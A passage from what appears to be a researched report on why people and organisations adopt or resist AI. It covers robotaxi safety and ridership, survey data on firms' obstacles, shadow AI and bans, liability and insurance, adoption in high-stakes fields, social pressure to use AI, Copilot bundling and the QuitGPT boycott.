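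Cruise's ridership fell to zero, but passengers didn't make that decision, and nobody knows how many would have kept riding. Waymo operated similar cars on the same streets, so its ridership is more informative. It provided about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 50,000 in May 2024. Between those dates, it gained permission to charge for rides throughout the city, so demand could have dipped briefly without showing in the totals. Still, there is no sign that the accident put people off robotaxis for long.

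The accident also did not noticeably increase fear in the country as a whole. In AAA's surveys, the share of drivers who were afraid of driverless cars was 68 percent in early 2023, 66 percent a few months after the accident, and 61 percent a year later. An earlier accident seems to have had more effect. The share rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, the month after a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. At that time almost nobody had ridden in a driverless car or knew anyone who had, so news reports were most people's only evidence.

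Waymo's own accidents have not stopped its growth either. One of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Weekly rides rose by about a quarter between early February and late March. But while cars are scarce, new passengers can replace those who leave, so total rides are a poor measure of how many people an accident scares away. Neither company had yet had a crash in which its car's own mistake killed a passenger, which would test riders' tolerance much more severely.

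### Experience or selection?

People who try a risky product early usually mind the risk less than others do, so high tolerance among users doesn't show that use made them tolerant. Webster (2026) finds in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* that experience with AI predicts who is ready to hand control to an agent, but confident people may have started using AI sooner.

The share of people still using Muse after a week rose from 30 to 45 percent as Meta took it to new countries. If selection alone were at work, that share should have fallen, because each new group of users would be less committed than the one before. A better product could explain the rise, as could a drop in the number of people who installed Muse only because of the publicity. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents appeal only to a small group of enthusiasts who had all joined by October.

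The Claude Code figures fit both explanations. Users who distrusted the agent may have quit before their 750th session, leaving only trusting users in the experienced group. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, which suggests that they also learned when it needed watching. People who had trusted it from the start would have had no obvious reason to interrupt more.

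Polls in San Francisco are better evidence because they covered voters in general, not only passengers. GrowSF, a local political group, found that support for robotaxis rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025. Early riders can't account for a 23-point change across the whole electorate. By then, many voters had ridden in a Waymo, knew someone who had, or had shared the road with hundreds of them. Cruise's departure may also have helped, since its cars had a reputation for blocking streets. But people can support robotaxis without wanting to ride in one.

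The first users of agents are probably tolerant mostly because more tolerant people try agents first. Experience partly explains why they delegate more over time, but it can also reduce tolerance. In the forecasting experiments, people lost confidence in a model after they saw it make mistakes. Robotaxi trips are usually uneventful, which encourages passengers to take more, but a user whose agent books the wrong restaurant in its first week has a reason to go back to booking for herself.

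OpenAI's extension of Dots to the $20 plan should make the two effects easier to separate. The company called its $100 subscribers "eager early adopters", according to Forlini, and the new users are likely to be more typical. If, after three months, the new users connect as many accounts and let Dots spend as much as the $100 subscribers did, then the early users' eagerness made little difference.

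## What holds organisations back?

Most firms that don't use AI say they have no use for it. Among firms that considered AI but don't use it, the most common reason is a lack of expertise, followed by doubts about the law and privacy. Cost matters less. Many employees use AI without permission, because they keep the time it saves while their employer bears most of the risk. Fields where mistakes have serious consequences have not been especially slow to adopt AI, although they seem to start with tasks where a mistake does little harm.

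### The reasons firms give

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked American firms that did not plan to use AI in the next six months why not. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the answers for North Carolina, where firms' use of AI and plans for it closely match the national figures. Firms could give more than one reason. About 63 percent said AI was not applicable to their business, 22 percent cited a lack of knowledge about AI, and 22 percent cited concerns about privacy or security. Only 7 percent cited cost, and 6 percent cited a lack of skilled workers.

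Eurostat's figures for 2025 show nearly the opposite order. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, reports that 70 percent of these companies lacked expertise and only 18 percent thought AI would not be useful to them. AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026) adds that 38 percent found it too expensive.

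The two surveys' results differ mainly because they cover different firms. Eurostat's percentages cover only firms that had considered AI but did not use it, which made up 11 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees. Another 20 percent used AI, so about 69 percent had neither used nor considered it. If all of those saw no use for AI, close to 90 percent of non-users would see no use for it, a higher share than in North Carolina.

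Mixing up these groups can make firms look far keener on AI than they are. In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, Markeviciute (2026) reports that only about 2 percent of medium-sized firms call AI not useful, and infers that most firms recognise its value. But that 2 percent is a share of all medium-sized firms, including those that Eurostat never asked because they already used AI or had not considered it.

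A third survey, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026), covers both users and non-users of AI. In early 2025, interviewers phoned 3,500 British firms with at least five employees and asked what was preventing them from adopting AI, or had prevented them in the past. A dash in the table means the source gives no figure.

| Reason | North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI | EU firms that considered AI but don't use it | UK firms, including users |
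|---|---|---|---|
| No use for it | 63% | 18% | 71% |
| Lack of skills or knowledge | 22% | 70% | 60% |
| Legal doubt | – | 54% | 28% |
| Privacy or security | 22% | 53% | – |
| Cost | 7% | 38% | 23% |

Lack of a use for AI therefore ranks first among the obstacles for firms in general, followed by lack of skills, then privacy and legal doubts, then cost. Distrust of AI's results is harder to rank because none of these surveys gives a comparable figure for it. The British firms that didn't use AI were more likely to distrust it than those that did, but most firms said their concerns about trust did not prevent or delay their use of it.

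Some firms that say they have no use for AI might find one if someone showed them what it could do. One British retailer told the interviewers that it was hard to picture an application of AI in a shop, and another said that the person there who knew most about AI didn't know what was available. Like the retired teacher who says she doesn't need a chatbot, a firm that sees little benefit may also have an unstated worry that would matter if the benefit were larger.

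### Why a common reason may not be the decisive one

A firm usually meets these obstacles one after another. It has to think of a use for AI before it looks for someone to run the project, and it may consult a lawyer only when it has a particular product in mind. A firm that stops at the first obstacle can't say much about the later ones.

The British answers fit this pattern. Among firms with no plans to adopt AI, 81 percent had not identified a use for it. Among firms planning to adopt it, 68 percent named limited skills, the most common obstacle, and 43 percent named unclear regulation, compared with 28 percent of all firms. Clearer regulation would probably help firms that plan to adopt AI more than those that don't, but only 5 percent of firms were planning to adopt it.

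The interviewers also asked how significant each obstacle was. Ethical concerns ranked highest, with 80 percent of the firms that named them calling them significant, but few firms named them. Multiplying the share of firms that named an obstacle by the share of those firms that called it significant gives a rough estimate of the share of firms it seriously affects.

| Obstacle | UK firms naming it | Of those, share calling it significant | All firms for which it is significant |
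|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools or platforms | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| Cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

This suggests that ethical worries are serious for a minority of firms and irrelevant to most. It still doesn't show which obstacle is decisive, because a firm can face several significant ones.

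Comparisons between large and small firms have a similar problem. Among European firms that had considered AI but did not use it, AI World finds that 71 percent of small firms and 65 percent of large ones lacked the skills, and concludes that the skills problem affects firms of every size about equally. But 55 percent of large firms already used AI, against 17 percent of small ones. Most large firms with the skills had already adopted AI and so were not in the group Eurostat asked, which makes the large firms in that group a poor guide to large firms in general.

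After firms adopt AI, other obstacles limit how much they use it. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports on a European Central Bank study in which about 70 percent of euro-area firms used AI, but only 7 percent called their use significant. In another survey, reported by Lab Manager, executives most often cited culture and organisational change as obstacles. Smaller companies seem to have more basic problems. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that high costs and skill shortages block wider use among small and mid-sized firms, most of which describe their use as limited and experimental.

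### Who gains and who bears the risk

A firm doesn't make these decisions as one person would. Suppose AI saves an employee $20 worth of time on each of two tasks, and she keeps the time. The expected loss from a leak or mistake is $2 when she uses it to draft a public notice and $50 when she uses it to summarise clients' files. She bears a tenth of any loss, through the risk of discipline. The security manager who approves software bears a twentieth, because he will get some of the blame, but gains nothing from her saved time. The firm bears the rest.

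| | Drafting a public notice | Summarising clients' files |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Expected loss | $2.00 | $50.00 |
| Net gain for everyone together | $18.00 | −$30.00 |
| Employee's net gain | $19.80 | $15.00 |
| Security manager's net gain | −$0.10 | −$2.50 |

The best policy would allow the first task and forbid the second, but the employee wants to use AI for both and the manager would rather she used it for neither. A firm can therefore have both an overcautious policy and reckless staff, and neither the policy nor the staff's behaviour shows how much risk its owners would accept.

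Some evidence on occupations fits this account. Equitable Growth finds that workers in jobs with a lot of autonomy use AI more than the suitability scores predict. These workers may need fewer people's permission, but they may also be more interested in new tools.

Employers can also be willing to adopt AI when their employees are reluctant. Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren’t using AI*, reports a Gallup survey in which nearly half of the workers who didn't use AI had ethical objections or concerns about data privacy and security. Others feared that AI would replace them, which would harm the employee but might save the firm money.

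### Unapproved use and bans

Surveys of workers consistently find a lot of unapproved AI use, often called shadow AI. In the largest, a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 44 percent of respondents admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61 percent had avoided revealing that they used it (*Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026). But people may also hide permitted use so that colleagues don't think less of their work.

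Other estimates vary with the question asked. In an August 2025 survey of 1,003 American workers, reported by MarketingProfs, 59 percent used AI tools that their employer had not approved. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* describes a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees at large organisations, up to a third of whom used AI without oversight from the IT department. Employers may not have forbidden the tools they haven't approved, so these figures depend partly on how clearly employers have explained their rules. Many of the surveys come from companies that sell security products or workplace technology.

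Fortune (2025) reports a sharper contrast, found by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Only 40 percent of companies had bought AI subscriptions, while employees at more than 90 percent regularly used personal AI tools for work. A company with 5,000 employees counts towards the 90 percent if a handful of them do this, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people are involved. The researchers also spoke to representatives of only 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders.

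Managers report a smaller gap between use by firms and use by employees. According to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 17.9 percent of American firms said they used AI, and 22.6 percent said their employees did. Part of this gap arises because the first question covered two weeks and the second covered six months.

Managers probably don't know about some of their employees' AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms whose employees use AI account for 41 percent of employment. About the same share of workers say they use generative AI for their jobs. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used it.

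Employers have good reason to worry about what staff share with AI tools. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. In IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites, organisations with a lot of unapproved AI use paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. Unapproved AI may not have caused the whole difference, because firms that fail to control AI may also have weak security in other ways.

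*Why shadow AI is probably happening in your company*, by Section, which sells AI training, comes closest to a test of bans. It reports that 43 percent of knowledge workers at companies that banned AI used it regularly, compared with 64 percent at companies with no stated policy. "Regularly" includes less than weekly use, since only about 23 percent of those under a ban used AI at least once a week.

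If bans caused the whole difference, they would reduce the number of users by about a third. But companies that ban AI may also have less use for it or employ more cautious people, and their workers are more likely to lie about using it. All three problems would make bans look more effective than they are.

A ban can also make the remaining use riskier. Three of the blind and low-vision software professionals interviewed for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) used AI on personal laptops to avoid being caught on company devices. Personal accounts may lack the data protections of a business contract, and the firm has no record of what its staff have shared. If a ban cuts use by a third but makes each remaining use 50 percent riskier, the total risk stays the same.

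Some of these professionals worked more slowly than their sighted colleagues if they obeyed a ban. One said they would not work at a company that didn't use generative AI. Another, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had deliberately ignored unapproved use that seemed responsible. This is apparently common. In the American survey, 57 percent of people who used unapproved tools said their manager knew and supported it.

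Providing an approved tool may work better than banning unapproved ones, but only if the tool meets employees' needs. The Journal of Accountancy reports that 52 percent of employees had approved AI tools at work, but only 33 percent said those tools fully met their needs. No study has randomly assigned similar offices to a ban, an approved tool or neither, and measured use from network records rather than self-reports.

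### Liability and insurance

A firm that uses AI usually remains responsible for the result. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2025, Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund for a report that was written with the help of generative AI and contained invented references.

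A large company could easily afford either sum. The risk is less predictable for a small professional firm whose mistake could cost a client millions. One architecture practice asked the British interviewers who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building's design. A firm can sometimes recover its losses from the AI developer, depending on their contract. Microsoft and several AI developers promise to defend business customers against some copyright claims, but those promises don't cover unsafe designs.

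European law is about to move some of the risk to developers. A revised product liability directive makes software makers liable for defective products that injure people, damage their private property or destroy personal data, even if the maker was not negligent. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a firm that loses money because AI mispriced a contract can't claim under it. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal to make it easier for people to sue over harm from AI.

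Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. With the broadest of these added, a general liability policy does not cover injuries, property damage or defamation arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion, which applies to any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals.

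Not all insurers have adopted these exclusions. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, but AIG said it had no plans to introduce exclusions yet. Some insurers see a business opportunity in covering AI risks. Munich Re has covered poor performance by AI systems since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing similar policies from the start-up Armilla in 2025.

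An insurance exclusion for AI mistakes should deter a firm only if the owner thinks a ruinous mistake is fairly likely. Suppose AI saves an accounting practice $40,000 a year, and its owner values the practice at $2 million. If she has no insurance and doesn't mind the gamble, she should still use AI unless the yearly chance of losing the practice to an AI mistake exceeds 1 in 50. But she has no good way to estimate that chance. Neither do insurers, which is one reason they exclude the risk.

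There is little sign so far that exclusions are reducing adoption. The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 to 25 percent in the year that Verisk's wording became available. Some of these firms may have bought cover for AI, and others may not have read their policies. Firms that haven't read their policies haven't knowingly accepted an uninsured risk, and they could change their behaviour quickly after a well-publicised refusal to pay a claim.

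### Fields where mistakes are costly

Finance is ahead of retail in adopting AI, whereas one might expect banks, hospitals, law firms and armies to lag behind shops if fear of mistakes were the main obstacle. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, 33.9 percent of American finance and insurance firms used AI in early May 2026, compared with 19.8 percent of all firms and around 14 percent of retailers. In the British survey, firms in finance and real estate were also more likely than average to use AI. Yet 81 percent of the finance and real estate firms that named unclear regulation as an obstacle called it significant, compared with 72 percent across all sectors.

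Regulation and high stakes may still slow adoption, despite this comparison. Banks do a lot of work with documents and numbers, which suits AI, while much of a shop's work is physical. Finance might have adopted AI even faster with fewer rules. A fairer test would compare fields with similar work, or different tasks within one field.

Doctors were not late adopters either. In a survey of nearly 1,200 American doctors by the American Medical Association, 66 percent used some form of AI in late 2024, up from 38 percent a year earlier. That is about twice the share of all workers who used generative AI for their jobs at the time, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the doctors' figure includes other kinds of AI. About 21 percent of doctors used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, while 12 percent used it to help with diagnosis. A doctor can correct a visit note before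 signing it, but a missed diagnosis may only become apparent when the patient gets worse.

In a Nuffield Trust survey of 2,108 British family doctors, published in December 2025, 28 percent said they used AI at work. Both users and non-users worried about professional liability, so that worry alone can't explain why some doctors used AI and others didn't.

Regulation may even help AI to spread in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. A hospital that buys one knows that a regulator has reviewed it, an assurance that a law firm buying a chatbot usually lacks. However, the number of authorised devices doesn't measure how much hospitals use them.

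Lawyers appear more hesitant. In the American Bar Association's 2024 survey, 30 percent used AI, up from 11 percent in 2023. That was close to the 31 percent of all American workers who used generative AI for their jobs in November 2024. Because lawyers spend much of their time reading and writing, one would expect them to be well above average. Plausible reasons for their hesitancy include confidentiality, the risk of invented citations, and hourly billing, under which a lawyer who finishes in half the time may earn half as much.

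Armed forces can also move quickly. NATO said it acquired Palantir's Maven, an AI system that helps commanders analyse the battlefield, in 2025, only six months after setting out its requirements. In December 2025, the US Department of Defense opened a chatbot service to about three million military and civilian staff. The department's much stricter policy on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

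Across these fields, high stakes seem to affect which tasks organisations give to AI more than whether they use it. Businesses in general also limit what they leave to AI. In the British survey, 84 percent of firms using AI had people provide at least some input or checking, and according to The Brussels Times, only 2 percent of European companies fully automate decisions.

### Does the speed of reorganisation set the pace?

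*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that adoption will take much longer than improvements in AI would suggest. A better model first has to become a useful product. People then have to learn what it's good for, and organisations have to change jobs, procedures and rules around it. Faster progress in models doesn't speed up these steps by the same amount. By calling AI "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that it will spread as electricity and the internet did, not that its effects will be small.

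"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Its example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but a 2021 study at a Michigan hospital found that it missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients.

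The example gives hospitals a reason to be cautious, but it is poor evidence that they are, because hundreds of them had installed the tool before the independent check. A hospital that already used Epic's records system could add the tool with little reorganisation, which may have mattered more to its managers than the lack of outside evidence.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI could transform society, but expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. They contrast this with "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, describes their example of drug development, in which AI may find promising drugs sooner while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues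 want institutions to reform instead of treating such delays as fixed.

Caution and organisational slowness are hard to separate, because some slow procedures were set up to limit risk. Clinical trials, for example, exist because people were unwilling to take untested drugs, so a company that waits for a trial is following an earlier decision about how much risk to tolerate. Other procedures have outlived their purpose, and Neely, a consultant, says the difficult part is telling them apart from the ones that still serve one.

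The best argument against this view is that sufficiently capable AI would fit into organisations as they are. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that firms must do a lot of tedious work to use a chatbot well, but could bring in a "drop-in remote worker" much like a new colleague. It would join calls, use the same software and ask questions when stuck. If such agents arrive before firms have finished adapting to weaker systems, he thinks their economic effect could come suddenly.

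The writer Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument in 2025. Firms hire people all the time, even though it's hard to judge a candidate in advance and new employees take months to learn the job. An AI worker could read all of a company's documents in minutes, and the company could copy it once it had learned the work. If firms still weren't using such systems widely, he argued, the most likely reason would be that the systems lacked abilities that human workers have, which would mean that slow adoption wasn't mainly due to the organisations themselves.

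The rapid growth in AI use among OpenAI's own researchers shows how fast adoption can be when agents fit existing work. But these researchers don't pay for what they use, and much of their work is code and experiments that computers can run. Most organisations depend more on unwritten knowledge, which an agent can't learn by reading files.

Managing the risk of agents' mistakes is another difficulty. An employer already answers for its staff's mistakes, so liability for a capable agent's mistakes would not be completely new. But thousands of copies of the same agent could make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human errors are more varied. A firm also can't rely on the fear of losing a job or licence to keep an agent careful. Employers might therefore have to change how they supervise work, even if they didn't have to change the work itself.

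Early experience with agents gives more support to Narayanan and Kapoor. In a survey of British firms that used or planned to use each kind of AI, 32 percent faced significant barriers to using agents, compared with 18 percent for text tools. However, the interviews took place in early 2025, and agents in 2026 can do far more without help. The results also don't show what will happen once an agent is as dependable as a good employee.

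### Telling caution from slow reorganisation

Caution and slow reorganisation both produce low adoption today, but they should respond to different things.

| What one could observe | If caution is the obstacle | If slow reorganisation is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| New and old firms doing the same work | Similar use | Much more use in new firms, which have fewer procedures to change |
| A developer agrees to pay for AI's mistakes | Use rises soon afterwards | Little change |
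| A firm gets free help to redesign its work | Little change | Use rises over months or years |
| Two tasks that need equal reorganisation but differ in stakes | Firms use AI for the low-stakes task first | Firms use AI for both at about the same time |

The evidence so far is indirect. The last row resembles how doctors have used AI for notes and diagnosis, which suggests that caution holds them back, although using AI for diagnosis may also require more reorganisation. The smallest American firms have recently used AI slightly more than those with five to nine employees. This is consistent with slow reorganisation, because a firm of three people has few procedures to rewrite. But size is a poor proxy for age, since many tiny firms are decades old.

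Most businesses that use AI have made no operational changes to support it, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. Firms therefore don't need to reorganise for the light use that is common now, but they may need to for the heavier use that is still rare. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) finds that AI adoption is associated with higher labour productivity, most clearly when firms use it for image recognition or to automate processes. Both uses probably take more work to set up than giving staff a chatbot. The association may also arise because more productive firms can better afford such projects.

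Changes in the law will provide another test of whether caution slows adoption. The AI Council at BCCI reports that in June 2026 the EU adopted an amendment delaying the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. If legal risk was holding firms back, adoption should now rise faster in high-risk uses than in others. Little or no difference would be harder to interpret, because a delay can also prolong doubt about what the rules will eventually require.

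A randomised trial would be more convincing. Researchers could divide several hundred similar firms into four groups and offer them insurance against AI's mistakes, help with reorganising their work, both, or neither. They would have to follow the firms for at least a year, because insurance can start within days but new procedures take months. If only the firms offered both used AI much more, neither the risk of mistakes nor the difficulty of reorganising would explain the low use on its own.

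## Can people refuse AI when others adopt it?

People can refuse AI, but refusing puts them at a greater disadvantage once their classmates, colleagues or competitors use it. In one experiment, parents were willing to pay over 60 percent more for a teenager's AI subscription if most other teenagers used AI than if few did, and learning about possible harm barely changed the amount. Other people use AI without choosing it, because it is built into their search engine or office software, or because their job requires it. Some school districts and towns refused AI in 2026, but there is no sign yet that this has reduced overall use.

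### Quitting alone and quitting together

The best evidence that people can feel forced to use a product comes from social media. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. If other students on their campus were deactivating too, they wanted $39. But they would have paid an average of $24 to have everyone's accounts deactivated, including their own, rather than nobody's.

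The students had some reason to answer honestly. According to a draft of Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram version of the experiment put the chance of this happening at about 45 percent.

The table uses the TikTok averages to show how well off a user would be in each situation, compared with a campus where nobody uses TikTok.

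| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have quit |
|---|---|---|
| She uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| She does not | −$79 | $0 |

She is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, but she would rather nobody used it than everyone did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A voluntary agreement to quit would probably not last, because once the others had left, going back would be worth $39 to her.

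When other students use TikTok, they raise V, the product's value in the adoption inequality, partly by making life without TikTok worse. A high V therefore doesn't mean that TikTok has made a student better off. The estimate that AI is worth $124.50 a month to the average American user has the same weakness, because it measures how much money people would want in exchange for giving up AI while their colleagues and classmates kept it.

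Not every user matched the average. In the 2023 draft, 64 percent of TikTok users and 48 percent of Instagram users were worse off because the app existed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, people put a large positive value on everyone having them, so a general dislike of technology can't explain the result. A chatbot that suggests recipes is probably more like a map app, since nobody loses if their neighbours use it too. A chatbot that improves college applications may be more like TikTok, because colleges compare applicants with each other.

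### AI at school and at work

In the closest study of AI, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 993 American parents of teenagers the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. Each parent gave four amounts, for cases where 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in a hundred then received the subscription if their stated amount was higher than a random sum of money, or received that sum if it was not.

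Each additional ten percentage points of use by other teenagers raised the average amount parents would pay by $1.83. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026) reports a total rise of about $11, which implies that the average went from roughly $18 to $29. Even $29 is only half the market price, so social pressure would not have persuaded the average parent to buy the subscription at full price.

About half of the parents also read about an experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions scored nearly 20 percent lower on a later test without it. These parents came to expect that AI would harm learning, while the others still expected it to help, but the two groups were willing to pay almost the same. The warning did increase the share of parents who would prefer that no student could use AI, from 44 to 57 percent, so evidence of harm may affect how people vote before it affects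 what they buy.

A follow-up experiment tested whether parents might also have taken AI's popularity as a sign of quality. Parents who were told that 80 percent of teenagers used AI did not rate it significantly higher than parents who were told 40 percent. A more serious weakness is that parents saw all four cases side by side, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers. The researchers also excluded about half the recruits for failing a question that tested whether they understood the payment rule.

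A mother who wishes that no student had AI may still want her son to learn to use it well if his classmates have it. In a national survey analysed in Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026), 57.6 percent of parents of middle and high school students wanted material on responsible AI use in all classes.

Students respond strongly to what their teachers expect. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) followed an introductory computing course over three years. About two-thirds of students used AI to improve their essays in 2024 and 2025, when it was optional, and more than nine in ten did in 2026, when teachers expected them to. If the 2026 class was otherwise similar, at least two-thirds of the students who would not have used AI by choice used it when expected to. Most students used it for grammar and presentation, so they may have complied without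 having AI do much of the work.

Students also use AI because they think it helps. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of Middlebury College in Vermont, AI use was higher in groups where more students believed it improved their learning. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) found that 51 percent of Americans aged 14 to 29 used AI at least weekly, but only 22 percent felt excited about it. So at least 29 percent used it weekly without feeling excited, though people can find a tool helpful without being excited about it. Another 19 percent never used AI, so refusal is still possible even for young people.

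Two weeks without AI may do some users good. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI for one day or two weeks, and the two-week break made participants less lonely and more social. The study accepted only people who would stop for $40 a week, which excluded those who valued AI most. It also didn't ask whether participants would have paid for everyone to stop, which would directly test whether AI users are in the same position as the students on TikTok.

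At work, social pressure can also discourage AI use. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), freelancers on an online marketplace who were competing for contract extensions relied on AI less when an evaluator could see how much they used it. They feared that relying on it would make them seem less confident in their own judgment. As a result, they missed about a quarter of the cases in which working with AI would have produced a better result than AI alone. Workers may therefore avoid AI when their boss can see them using it, even if they would want its help when only the finished work is visible.

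Other employers require their staff to use AI. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that the company now expected everyone to use it. That summer, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had fired engineers who had no good reason for not trying the AI coding tools he had told them to use. Under such a rule, employees who refuse can lose their salary, so their use of AI is almost no evidence that they tolerate its costs and risks.

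### AI that comes with something else

Many people get AI as part of a product they already use. Sixty percent of American adults read the AI summaries above search results, but only about half use chatbots, so at least a tenth read the summaries without using a chatbot. Another 10 percent told Gottfried and colleagues they weren't sure whether they read the summaries, so they are unlikely to have made a deliberate choice.

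In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid Google's AI summaries for one group, sent every search to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for another, and changed nothing for a third. The people without summaries searched as often as before and were just as satisfied. More than 95 percent of them noticed no change or weren't sure.

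Many more people in the AI Mode group removed the extension, and some installed other software to get ordinary search results back. Keeping the extension earned them a bonus, so some gave up money to avoid AI Mode. People seem to tolerate AI they can scroll past, but resist it when it replaces something they relied on. But some may have disliked the page because it was unfamiliar, and they had only two weeks to get used to it.

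Outside an experiment, people have to make some effort to remove Google's AI Overviews. Tom's Guide's *Tired of Google's AI Overviews?* recommends a browser extension that removes them, but people who are only mildly annoyed are unlikely to install it. Most of the more than two billion people who use the summaries each month have therefore shown only that the summaries don't bother them enough to look for a way to remove them.

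Bundling can also make people pay for AI they don't want. Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its Microsoft 365 office software and raised the Australian price of a personal plan by A$50 a year, to A$159, as iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reported. Suppose a subscriber values the office software at A$250 a year and Copilot at A$20. If her only alternative is to cancel, she keeps the bundle because she gains A$111 from it, although she would gain A$141 from the old plan at A$109. She would keep the bundle even if she disliked Copilot enough to pay A$30 to be rid of it.

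Microsoft had a plan without Copilot, but Australia's competition regulator took the company to court in 2025 for allegedly failing to tell roughly 2.7 million customers about it (ACCC, *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*). Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to customers who didn't want Copilot. So many people applied that the website struggled, according to iTnews' *M365 portal buckling as demand for Copilot refunds soar*.

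The rush shows that some subscribers had not wanted Copilot at that price. Their number is unclear, because no one has published a count of refunds, and some people who liked Copilot may have preferred the money. Britain's competition regulator opened a similar investigation in July 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*. Both cases are reasons to be cautious about figures that count everyone on a bundled plan as an AI customer.

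### Boycotts

QuitGPT, a youth-led campaign urging people to delete ChatGPT, was the largest consumer boycott of an AI company in 2026. Its supporters worry about OpenAI's power and influence, according to Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026). They also object to political donations by the company's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million to a group supporting Donald Trump. By June, QuitGPT said 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

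That same month, ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users, according to AdNews' *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* (2026). The pledges amount to 0.07 percent of that number, too few to show in the total. They could matter more among subscribers. Faisal estimates that roughly six million Americans pay for AI, which implies that about five million pay OpenAI. If every pledge came from one of these subscribers and they all kept their word, OpenAI would lose 14 percent of its American subscribers. The real loss must be smaller, since many of those who pledged probably used the free version or lived outside the United States.

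AdNews also mentions a drop in ChatGPT's paid subscriptions, but the boycott may not have caused it. Rivals were releasing better models, and subscribers often switch when that happens. The card records analysed by Egan and colleagues end in April, two months before QuitGPT announced 700,000 pledges, so they can't show whether the boycott caused the drop.

Even a successful boycott of OpenAI might not reduce the use of AI. Consumers see chatbots as interchangeable, as Lisa (2026) notes in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, so boycotters might switch to another company's chatbot instead of giving up AI.

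### School bans and votes on data centres

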